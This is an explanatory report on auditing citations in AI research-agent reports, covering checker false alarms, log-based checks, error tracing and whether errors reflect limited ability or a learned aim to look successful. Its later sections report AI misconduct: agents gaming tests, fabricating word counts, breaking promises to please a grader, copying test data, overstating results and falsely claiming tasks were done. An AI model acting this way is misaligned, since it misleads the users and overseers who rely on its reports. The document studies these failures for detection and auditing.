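2. It follows any link or identifier in the reference.
3. It queries eight scholarly databases.
4. It searches the web.

CiteTracer can also report that it couldn't settle a case, such as when a reference uses an author's nickname or gives a page range that no database records. In a test, CiteTracer recognized all 271 such cases, while GPT-5.5 recognized 78 and labelled 174 as hallucinated. CiteTracer had an advantage because the researchers created the cases from the same definitions it uses, but the result still shows how readily a general-purpose model labels a reference as fabricated when evidence is merely missing.

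CiteTracer also labelled 6.8% of correct references as hallucinated when it read them from PDFs, and 3.3% when it received them as structured data. About half of its false alarms on PDFs therefore seem to come from misreading the file.

### How often checkers reject real sources

Independent tests have found much higher rates of false alarms. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free tools on 104 references they had checked by hand. Of these, 33 were fabricated or had serious errors, and 71 were correct.

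| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Correct references flagged (of 71) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one bad reference but flagged half of the correct ones. The references came from three documents, and one contained 26 of the 33 bad references, so the ranking of the tools could easily change with other documents. HalRef is also designed for PDFs in the layout of one family of conferences, which may explain its poor result.

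Badalova and Mayr attribute the false alarms partly to misread PDFs and gaps in the databases. The database records can also be wrong. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, the most common problem was a mismatch between the reference printed in a paper and the publisher's data about it. A checker that relies on the publisher's data will flag a correct reference when that data is wrong.

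Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, ran a much larger test in two parts. The first used clean records of real papers and deliberately altered references. The second used references from real manuscripts, of which 2,889 were correct and 467 were not. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 correct references in the first part, but it flagged 1,379 (48%) of the correct ones in the second. On the same manuscripts, the researchers' own system wrongly flagged 149 correct references and caught 444 of the 467 bad ones.

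Shi and colleagues argue that the altered references resemble natural errors, because the commercial checker GPTZero caught 72% of the bad references in both parts. But it also flagged 17% of the correct references in the first part and 47% in the second. A test on clean records can therefore accurately estimate how many bad references a checker will catch but badly underestimate its false alarms.

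Missing records caused similar trouble in law. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) took excerpts from briefs that American lawyers had filed before 2022 and planted five kinds of error: nonexistent cases, mismatched case names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated rulings. They added 300 statements that language models had written about court rulings. AI agents then looked for the errors, using web search and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

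GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained one. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 caught 62.8%, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. Someone who plans to check every flag by hand may prefer GPT-5, while someone who can check only a few will waste less time with Claude Code.

GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. The agents often couldn't check page numbers, because about a fifth of the opinions they retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. For many cases, only paid databases have this information.

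The test also included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener didn't recognize. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 through other sources and left 33 unresolved. "Unresolved" is the right verdict when a database has no record of a citation and nothing else contradicts it.

A checker's flags are less reliable when bad references are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 references are bad, a rate within the range Zhao and colleagues estimated for papers and preprints. A checker as good as the one in *CiteAudit* would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 51 correct references, so about five out of six flags would be false alarms. The flags can narrow down what a person needs to check, but they don't justify accusing an author of fabrication on their own.

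### Comparing citations with the log

The third check looks for unread citations, and it requires the trajectory.

*Wayfinder* (Romero and Karypis, 2026) keeps a document only if the agent cited it and one of the agent's tools returned it. Suppose an agent cites documents A, B and D, and its searches returned A, B and C. This rule keeps A and B. It discards D, which the agent may have invented or remembered from training, and C, which the agent retrieved but didn't cite.

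Romero and Karypis designed the rule for Wayfinder, not for auditing reports. Wayfinder helps workplace agents learn which chats, inboxes or wikis to search, and it learns only from documents that pass the rule. But an agent can retrieve a document, cite it and still be looking in the wrong place. In Romero and Karypis's experiments, only 71 to 73% of the places these documents came from held information relevant to the question.

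The rule also treats a search result the same as a page the agent has read. An auditor can make the rule stricter by requiring that the agent opened the page or that the search returned a long extract from it. The log should show how much text the agent received, since a page can load successfully without its main content.

If the log includes the text of the pages the agent read, the auditor doesn't need to download them again. Hirsch and colleagues took the source text from the logs for this reason. A paywall can block a later download, and a page may have changed since the agent read it. A reader with only the finished report can't tell whether an unsupported citation was wrong from the start or the page changed afterwards.

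### Comparing every claim with every source

The usual test of support compares a claim with the source cited for it. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, ICLR 2026) compared each claim with every source in the report's list. This can reveal that a claim has the wrong citation but is supported by another source in the list.

The researchers asked nine public search and research systems 303 questions in August 2025. There were 168 debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and 135 questions from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. An AI model split each answer into statements, and a program downloaded the sources. They then built two tables, or matrices, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The citation matrix marks which sources each statement cites, and the factual-support matrix marks which sources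 support it, according to an AI judge.

The table below combines the two matrices for an invented answer with four statements and four sources.

| Statement | Source A | Source B | Source C | Source D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cited, supports | Supports | | |
| 2 | Cited | Supports | | |
| 3 | | | Cited | |
| 4 | Supports | Cited, supports | | |

Statements 2 and 3 both have unsupported citations. Statement 2 is a misattribution because it cites source A, but only source B supports it. No listed source supports statement 3.

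DeepTRACE calculates eight measures, the first two of which apply only to debate questions.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-sided answer | The answer doesn't include statements on both sides of the debate | Not applicable |
| Overconfident answer | The answer is one-sided, and an AI judge gives its tone the highest of five confidence ratings | Not applicable |
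| Relevant statements | Share of statements that help answer the question | 4 of 4 |
| Uncited sources | Share of listed sources that no statement cites | 1 of 4 (D) |
| Unsupported statements | Share of relevant statements that no listed source supports | 1 of 4 (statement 3) |
| Source necessity | Share of listed sources needed to support every statement that has support | 1 of 4 (B) |
| Citation accuracy | Share of citations whose source supports the statement | 2 of 4 |
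| Citation thoroughness | Share of all supporting links between statements and sources that the answer cites | 2 of 5 |

A high score for thoroughness isn't always good for the reader. An answer that cites only the best of five sources supporting a fact gets a fifth of the possible credit for that fact.

The paper's figures for source necessity may also be too high. In its worked example, this measure is the smallest number of sources needed to support all the statements. But the algorithm it names solves a different problem. If two copies of the same press release supported the same two statements, the algorithm would count both copies as necessary, though one would be enough.

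The next table shows four of the measures for the systems that the researchers tested in a deep research mode. You.com had two such modes.

| System | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Unsupported statements | One-sided answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (GPT-5) | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| You.com, Deep Research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
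| Perplexity | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% | 80.1% |
| You.com, ARI | 39.3% | 96.8% | 62.9% | 0.0% |

The *DeepTRACE* abstract reports citation accuracy of 40 to 80%. The system that listed by far the most sources, about 199 per answer, had the lowest accuracy.

Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's reports had about six citations each, and 58% of them, or between three and four, were accurate. The reports also had about seven relevant statements each, but if 97.5% of those lacked any support, the accurate citations had almost no statements to support. For OpenAI's agent and You.com's ARI, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%, although they are separate measures. The range for citation accuracy is probably about right, since it is similar to what Onweller and colleagues found, but the figures for unsupported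 statements need more caution.

### How far to trust the judge of support

DeepTRACE required about 80,000 judgements of whether a source supports a statement, far too many for people to make, so an AI judge made them. Two annotators judged 100 of the same cases, and the correlation between their judgements and the AI's was 0.62, where 1 would be perfect. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this moderate agreement.

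Other tests of AI judges have had better results. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges agreed with two human annotators on 80 to 95% of claims. Gemini 3 Flash caught all 46 claims that one annotator found unsupported. But GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the other annotator considered supported, apparently because it was stricter about exaggeration. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports, the AI judge and an expert also agreed closely, at 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge checked whether the cited law or case exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it applies to the matter at hand.

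AI judges do worst on borderline cases. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) examined 378 cases in which six judges had disagreed and a person made the final decision. Individual judges matched the person's decision on whether the source supported the claim only 43 to 67% of the time. The judges also differed in strictness. GPT-5.4-mini passed 49.2% of the pairs it evaluated, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 28.4%.

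### Finding the agent that made the mistake

Uncited claims are harder to count than bad citations because many sentences don't need a citation. To measure citation recall, Hirsch and colleagues have an AI judge decide first whether a sentence needs a citation and then whether its sources support it. On 20 questions, recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, an open-source system that uses a smaller model. TrajectoryKit often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it. Its RACE scores for report quality were still competitive with MS-Agent's.

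To find out where a mistake began, the researchers compare a sentence that an agent wrote with the material that this agent received. They assume that the material is correct, so they don't blame an agent for mistakes it inherited. The test has four steps, one for each of their four types of error:

1. An AI model finds every passage in the agent's material that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
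2. The test removes passages that arrived without a source. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. The test looks for citations on the sentence itself. If it has none, the error is an uncited output.
4. The test keeps only passages whose sources the sentence cites. If these don't support the sentence, it has insufficient citations.

A sentence that passes all four steps is correct relative to what the agent received. A sentence in one AI-Q report gave average durations of 10, 27 and 26 months for three kinds of central bank portfolio and cited a World Bank survey. The orchestrator had received those figures in a note that cited a different World Bank document, so the sentence failed the fourth step.

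A hallucination in this sense can still be true. AI-Q's orchestrator wrote about Japanese consumers' willingness to pay for food safety and included details that weren't in its notes. Some of these details appear in the article it cited, which suggests that they came from the model's training data. A reader who opened the article would find support for those details, so only a comparison with the log could reveal that they weren't in the notes.

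To trace a faulty sentence in the final report, the researchers first test the orchestrator's work. If it passes, they follow the supporting passages back to the agent that wrote them and test that agent's work the same way. They stop when they find a mistake or reach an original source.

They compared the method with human judgement on 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two annotators labelled each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The method's label matched the human label in 76% of cases. With only 50 sentences, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 63% to 86%.

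In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the orchestrator, and almost all the rest came from the researcher agents. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the others were citation mistakes. The orchestrator's large share is surprising because the researchers did worse when tested separately, with mistakes in 70.8% of sampled sentences, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator.

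Part of the explanation is that many of the researchers' sentences never reach the final report. The tracing method also starts at the orchestrator and stops at the first mistake, so if both the orchestrator and a researcher made a mistake on the same sentence, it counts only the orchestrator's. Fixing the orchestrator could therefore expose errors by the researchers that the first count missed.

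Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researchers' notes with excerpts from the sources, and the other added an instruction to the orchestrator not to use information without a citation.

| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality (RACE) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original AI-Q | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Source excerpts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
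| Instruction to use only cited information | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Each change raised citation recall by about 5 percentage points. Citation precision, the share of citations that support their claims, also rose. But the recall figures have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the gains in recall could be partly or wholly due to chance. Both changes are worth trying because they require few resources and neither noticeably lowered the quality score. After the second change, the orchestrator's share of the errors fell to 77.0% and the researchers' share rose from 14.8% to 23.0%.

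### Looking for evidence the report leaves out

A report can cite real sources accurately and still mislead by leaving out those that disagree. The easiest check is whether the report presents more than one side. Another is to ask the question again, worded from the opposite side. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that OpenAI's agent could give one-sided answers for either side of the same debate, depending on how they worded the question.

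The log can show whether the agent retrieved contrary evidence and then ignored it. This is hard to check with existing logs because they don't link evidence to claims. Rasheed and colleagues propose storing these links while the agent works, including where evidence contradicts a claim. They also propose measuring how openly a report discloses conflicts in its evidence and how much effort the report takes to audit.

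A log can also contain signs that the agent stopped too soon. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested agents on questions whose answer didn't appear in any single document, though two separate chains of records led to it. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking document that directly stated a wrong answer. This lowered the accuracy of the research agent MiroFlow, running on GPT-5.4, by 48 percentage points. Agents that accepted the wrong answer tended to search for less time and read fewer of the records.

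A report that repeated this wrong answer would pass all the other checks, because the document exists, the agent read it, and it supports the claim. A short search gives an auditor a reason to search further, though it doesn't prove there was a mistake, since some questions are easy.

An agent's early findings influence what it searches for next and when it stops, so the documents it reads are not a representative sample. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) describes a statistical way to measure the resulting bias. The method starts with a fixed pool of documents and predicts whether each one supports or opposes the conclusion. It then corrects these predictions using the documents the agent read and how likely the agent was to choose each one. Pollsters make a similar correction when some groups are less likely to answer.

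The correction needs a log that records the probability of each choice, which an ordinary list of searches doesn't include. Even with such a log, the correction can only show whether the agent's reading was representative of the pool. If the pool lacks the contrary studies, an auditor still has to look for them elsewhere.

### A worked audit

An auditor rarely has time to read the source for every citation in a long report, but can estimate the share of unsupported citations by checking a random sample. If the sources for 6 of 30 sampled citations don't support the report's claims, the estimate is 20%.

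The sample could be unusually good or bad, so the estimate needs a range. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses the sample share p, the sample size n and a constant z, which is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.2 and n = 30, the interval is (0.264 ± 0.157) / 1.128, so about 10 to 37% of the report's citations could be unsupported. If the auditor checked 120 citations and found 24 unsupported, the estimate would still be 20%, but the range would narrow to about 14 to 28%.

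The calculation assumes that the auditor chose the citations at random. The first 30 in the report may be better or worse than the rest, and the most suspicious 30 are probably worse. The calculation also treats all citations as equally important. An auditor should separately check every citation behind the main conclusions, because a report with few bad citations may still have one supporting its most important claim.

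An automatic checker can cover every citation, but its mistakes change the result. Suppose a checker flags 25% of a report's citations as unsupported. Earlier tests showed that it flags 80% of truly unsupported citations (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of supported ones (its specificity). The corrected share is

(flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which is (0.25 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.7, or about 21%.

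In a set of 1,000 citations, about 214 would be unsupported, and the checker would flag 171 of them. It would also flag 79 of the 786 supported citations, for a total of 250 flags. The corrected figure of 21% is close to the original 25% only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Almost a third of the flagged citations are fine, and the checker has missed 43 bad ones. The auditor can't use the correction to identify which citations were wrongly flagged or missed.

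The corrected share also depends heavily on the checker's error rates. It would be 15% if specificity were 85% instead of 90%, and 27% if specificity were 95%.

In *CiteAudit*, GPT-5.2 had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 100% on clean records, but it flagged 52% of the references from real manuscripts. An auditor who corrected this figure with the error rates from the clean records would conclude that 57% of the references were bad, when the true share was 14%. To avoid this error, the auditor can hand-check a random sample of the citations the checker flagged and another of those it passed, and use these to estimate the share of bad citations in the report.

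## Whether this is a mistake or a learned aim

A report that cites unread papers and describes checks nobody made looks dishonest whether the model lost track of what it had read, learned to use phrases that training rewarded, or shaped its work to look good. These causes need different remedies. Better notes would help a model that lost track, but a model that aims to look thorough could use them to write a more convincing report.

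### Guessing and losing track

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical version of the first account, limited ability. They start with a model that has only learned to continue text, and compare two tasks: writing a true statement and recognizing one. To test recognition, they take an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, and count a statement as "recognized" if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

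error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in recognizing − (number of true statements / number of false ones) − calibration error

The calibration error measures how far the model's probabilities are off overall, and is usually small at this stage. A person's birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the second term is tiny. If the training text never gave that birthday, the model can only tell true dates from false ones by chance, so its error rate is one half. The bound is then close to 100%, which means almost any date the model writes will be wrong.

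This extends an earlier result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which gave references to nonexistent articles as an example of hallucination. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The page numbers of a rarely cited paper are a similar fact, which is consistent with the higher rates of fabricated references on little-studied subjects.

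The theory's second part explains why later training doesn't remove these errors. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so guessing always beats admitting ignorance. If benchmarks deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the guess was more likely right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because a few extra tests for hallucination wouldn't outweigh all the others.

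They say the analysis also covers models that search, since an agent whose search finds nothing must still choose between guessing and admitting that it found nothing. But the formula does little to explain why an agent with the right page in its context window would cite a different one. Under the limited-ability account, such errors come from overload, cut-off pages and handoffs between agents.

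The part about scoring also involves habit, not only ability. A model has learned a habit if it could say "I don't know" but guesses because guesses received higher rewards in training.

### Rewarded habits and a drive to look successful

On the second account, training has left the model with many such habits, none of which serves a goal. If reports that ended with "all references have been cross-verified" scored slightly better in training, the model might add the sentence everywhere, even to a report with no references. In the rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model became wordy when it was rewarded mostly for additions, which shows how easily such a habit could form.

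The third account is that the models have a more general drive to appear successful. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued for this in April 2026 in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, mostly on hard tasks and often unsupervised for long stretches. The models tended to skip the awkward parts of a task, say they had finished, and list at length what they had done. They almost never volunteered doubts about the quality of their work.

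In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other things while it waits. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the new versions. In its summary, the model described the old code as kept for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had carried out the conversion, it said it hadn't.

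Greenblatt calls this apparent-success-seeking, meaning that the model tries to look as if it performed well, across many kinds of task and possibly at the expense of other objectives. He suspects something closer to "subconscious" drives combined with motivated reasoning, and does not think it is a coherent misaligned goal or intentional sabotage. He attributes much of the behaviour, perhaps most, to a jumble of motivations that happened to score well in training, and thinks the main cause is poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. He is unsure how much of what he saw was misalignment and how much was lack of ability.

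His evidence is mostly one person's experience with models that Anthropic has since replaced, and he says his way of using them probably brings out the problem. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on work like his. He expects it to last longest on tasks where human experts often disagree and checking is about as hard as doing the work, which is true of many research questions.

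A critic who uses similar models every day accepts most of these observations but thinks they describe reflexes. The critic argues that a model seeking a user's approval would stop overselling once it learned that the user dislikes it. Models readily agree that the user dislikes overselling, but getting them to stop is very hard.

The critic also finds that models notorious for cheating on benchmarks hardly ever cheat in ordinary programming work. The suggested explanation is that when a task looks automatically graded, models may pursue the score by whatever means work, while on other tasks they mostly cooperate, apart from some annoying verbal habits. One objection to this hypothesis is that tasks that look graded also tend to be long and unsupervised, so the length could explain the cheating instead. A deep research request arguably has both features, since the agent works alone for a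 long time and then submits a finished document.

Greenblatt and the critic both expect a model to have a collection of tendencies left over from training. They disagree about whether those tendencies have enough in common to predict what the model will do in a situation that training never covered.

### Five predictions

Any of the three accounts can explain a bad citation after the fact. They differ more in what they predict.

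| Question | Limited ability | Rewarded habits | Drive to appear successful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do the errors flatter the report? | Some do, and others make it look worse | Mostly, because training removed errors that looked bad | Mostly, even in unfamiliar situations |
| Does announced checking change them? | Little, apart from any effect of extra effort | Little | Yes, mainly in whatever the model expects the checker to examine |
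| Can the model say what it did not read? | Often not | Often, if someone asks | Often, but it may hold back if admitting it has a cost |
| Do plain instructions stop them? | Only where the model is able to comply | Not reliably | The named fault may stop, and another that serves the same purpose may replace it |
| Do they appear outside research? | Wherever tasks are hard | Wherever a task resembles the training that rewarded them | In most tasks that are hard to check |

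### The direction of the errors

Many errors in research reports are signs of confusion, since they don't make the reports look more thorough. In the misattributions that Zhan and colleagues counted, the agent had already retrieved the right document but cited the wrong one, and the right link would have looked just as good. Losing the link to Warren Buffett's letter, or leaving internal codes in the text where references should be, doesn't make a report look more thorough either.

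Other errors do make the report look better. MiroFlow claimed to cover more than 25 tablets but listed 14, and in none of the earlier examples does an agent claim to have done less than it did. But auditors look for exaggeration. When Singha Roy and colleagues measured how far conclusions went beyond their sources, their scale could not record a conclusion that was too cautious. A fair count would also include figures that the report understated and checks that the agent made but didn't mention.

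Even if most of an agent's errors make its reports look better, that wouldn't prove that the agent aims to make them look better. Suppose an untrained agent makes ten errors per report that look bad, such as broken references, and ten that look good, such as invented statistics. If graders notice most of the first kind and few of the second, training might remove eight of the first and one of the second. Nine of the remaining eleven errors would then flatter the report, although all eleven are still just mistakes. Ordinary text prediction could also add flattering errors, because published reports usually describe checks that somebody completed.

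The direction of an assistant's errors can be evidence that limited ability isn't the only cause, but it can't show whether the assistant has learned a set of habits or a drive to appear thorough.

### When the model expects a check

An obvious experiment is to tell the agent that someone will open every link and see whether it takes more care. But a cooperative model might do so simply because it has learned from the warning that the user cares about the links. A capable model might also recognize the warning as a test and behave accordingly.

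*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) got around the second problem by changing what the model believed before it saw the task. The team, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the two preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task where they had to either keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to finish.

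A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The company's leadership wanted the opposite each time, so the model mostly followed the grader's preference over the company's. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The grader's supposed preferences on trivial matters, such as double quotes, also gained influence as training went on, averaged over 14 coding tests. The model's preferences changed much less when the documents set two parties against each other and neither was the grader.

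This is hard to explain as a fixed reflex, because the behaviour changed with beliefs about the grader. The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that had been trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model, which suggests that narrow habits can develop into something broader.

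The o3 versions had no safety training, though, and none of the tasks was a research report. As a side effect, the earlier version broke far fewer promises after either set of documents than before, probably because both sets talked about honesty so much. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, so a result on promises doesn't carry over to citations, even for the research agent that OpenAI built on o3.

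The same design would work for research agents. One copy of an agent would learn that graders read every cited page, and the other that graders count references. If the first copy then opened more pages and the second listed more sources, it would be hard to explain the difference by confusion or a fixed habit.

### Whether a model can list what it skipped

A model that has lost track of its sources can't identify the ones it didn't read, but one that acts from habit or to look good often could, because its context window may still contain a record of the pages it opened. When Greenblatt asked whether the model had followed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't, so the information was evidently available. But the model may have worked this out only when he asked, by looking back over its log, as a different model could have done. Its answer doesn't prove that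 it took the omission into account when it wrote its summary.

OpenAI has tried training models to make such admissions. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers a question and then writes a confession, which lists what a good answer should have achieved, says whether its own answer did so, and notes any uncertainties. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and the model keeps whatever reward the answer earned, so admitting to a trick does not reduce that reward.

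They argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the second reward. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, training will favour fooling them. Suppose a false confession would also fool its judge half the time. An honest confession still earns more if the judge can confirm it more than half the time, which is easy when the model shows exactly how it cheated.

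In one experiment, the model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The researchers deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence regardless of its length, much as a research agent might write that it has verified all references. As training went on, the judge missed more and more of these failures, but the model's confessions, scored by the same weak judge, became almost perfectly accurate.

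Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training on several kinds of misconduct. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was much more likely to name the objective it had failed, whereas the earlier version had often said it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. On the test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, confessions appeared to get worse after training. Most of those cases were borderline ones in which the model admitted to wrong answers but not to its reason for giving them.

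Confessions failed more often when the original fault came from genuine confusion than when it was intentional, and this is the most useful finding for deciding between the three accounts. If a research agent could accurately list the citations it hadn't read, confusion alone would be a poor explanation for its behavior. Barak and colleagues don't describe testing this, but a developer could ask an agent for the list and compare it with the log.

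The result would depend on the system's design. An orchestrator that receives only notes can't verify which pages the searcher opened, however honest its confession. Some confessions are also much harder to check than others. A log can show that the agent never opened a page, but no simple record can confirm the statement "I found no serious evidence against this conclusion". If the judge can't check such a statement, a false one may receive as much reward as a true one. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may honestly report the faults it is asked about but omit those nobody thought to ask about.

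### Plain instructions

Greenblatt tried hard to stop his models from finishing early. He instructed them to be thorough and to resist their bias towards stopping, but they often ignored these instructions. A checklist at the end of the task and a second model that reviewed the work both helped, though the first model gave the reviewer excuses, such as time constraints that didn't exist. He then blocked the first model from exiting until it had printed a statement that it had thoroughly completed the task, and it sometimes printed the statement when this wasn't true.

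The changing excuses look more like the product of a drive than of one fixed reflex, because whenever Greenblatt ruled one out, the model gave another. But a model with many habits could also produce a series of different excuses. Limited ability also explains some of the behavior. Opus 4.6, which has a much larger context window, left fewer tasks badly incomplete, and Greenblatt attributes most of that improvement to the larger window.

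A small experiment on another everyday task gave a more hopeful result. A developer asked four models to improve a spam filter that ran on a language model. The filter's instructions contained a few sample messages, and the developer wanted about ten new ones unlike them. The request also included the test messages used to score the filter. Copying those into the samples would raise the score without improving the filter. In 20 attempts each, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never copied a test message, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 11 and Qwen3-coder in 15. Only two of those 26 answers disclosed the copying.

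The developer then pointed out that some samples looked identical to the test messages and asked for new ones. Copying continued in 5 of the 26 cases, so one plain correction mostly worked. The first request hadn't explicitly forbidden copying, and some models may have misunderstood it. The test used a single task and 20 attempts per model, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

The closest evidence for research agents comes from Hirsch and colleagues, who told AI-Q's orchestrator to use only information with a citation. AI-Q's citations became slightly more accurate, but any of the three accounts could explain such a small effect. A better test would forbid one fault, such as invented checks, and then look for others that serve the same purpose, such as extra headings or a longer list of sources. If those increased, that would suggest a drive.

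### Outside research reports

The clearest cases of overstatement beyond literature reports come from Owen and Bye, who asked models to invent a training technique. The models' write-ups glossed over the repeated runs behind their scores. The transcripts show that both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol recognized that the reruns would falsely inflate their results, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. But Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the behaviour reflects intentional cheating, genuine confusion or incoherence.

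The gap between claims and results was large. Fable 5 reported an improvement when its technique had produced none. Sol's technique achieved at most 35% of the gain from a method published by human researchers. That fell to 15% once Owen and Bye allowed for slower training and counted only the part of the method that met the rules.

Newer models, which had probably seen the human method in training, also overstated how original their work was. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding that method. It searched the starting code for the method's name but never mentioned the method in its write-up. Claude Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main innovation, although it contributed little to the score.

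These were still research tasks that ended in a write-up. The false word counts, the copied test messages, Greenblatt's unfinished conversion and OpenAI's tests with missing images all came from tasks unrelated to research, so behaviour that creates an appearance of success is not unique to research reports. How general it is remains unclear, because several of these cases come from tests designed to provoke it or from unusually hard work. The critic's experience suggests that it can be rare in ordinary programming, at least for some users.

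### An aim confined to research reports

A model could also be cooperative in general and have a proxy aim only when it writes research reports. It would follow instructions and admit failures when fixing a program or summarizing a contract. When asked for a research report, it would still try to answer the question, but if looking thorough conflicted with being thorough, it would choose to look thorough. It would also adapt to the reader, adding references for one who seemed to count them and a methods section for one who seemed to value rigour.

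Training could produce this split if developers scored different tasks differently. Code has to pass tests, and a person may notice at once when a chatbot misunderstands a request. But if the judge scoring research reports never opens the sources, training rewards the model for looking thorough in that one kind of task. The model wouldn't need a hidden plan beyond the report.

A high error rate can't show that an agent has a learned aim, because the evidence for an aim is how the errors change with circumstances. The table gives hypothetical shares of unsupported citations for three agents, each tested equally often under two beliefs about the checker.

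| Agent | Expects a checker who reads the sources | Expects a checker who counts the references | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, loses track of its sources | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| B, adjusts to the checker | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| C, adjusts but is more capable | 1% | 9% | 5% |

B and C both shape their reports to suit the checker, and A doesn't. An audit that measured only the average error rate would miss this difference and rate A and B equally bad and C much better. A low error rate is no more conclusive than a high one, since C could place its few unsupported citations where they are least likely to be caught.

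To show that B's aim is confined to research reports, a tester would have to repeat the comparison on other tasks and find no such gap. Those tasks would need to be about as difficult, long and hard to check as research reports. Otherwise a model with a general aim could seem to have a confined one, because research reports give it the best opportunities. The behaviour may also be triggered by something other than research, such as long unattended runs. In that case, B would behave well when it answered a research question in conversation and badly when it worked alone for hours on a business plan.
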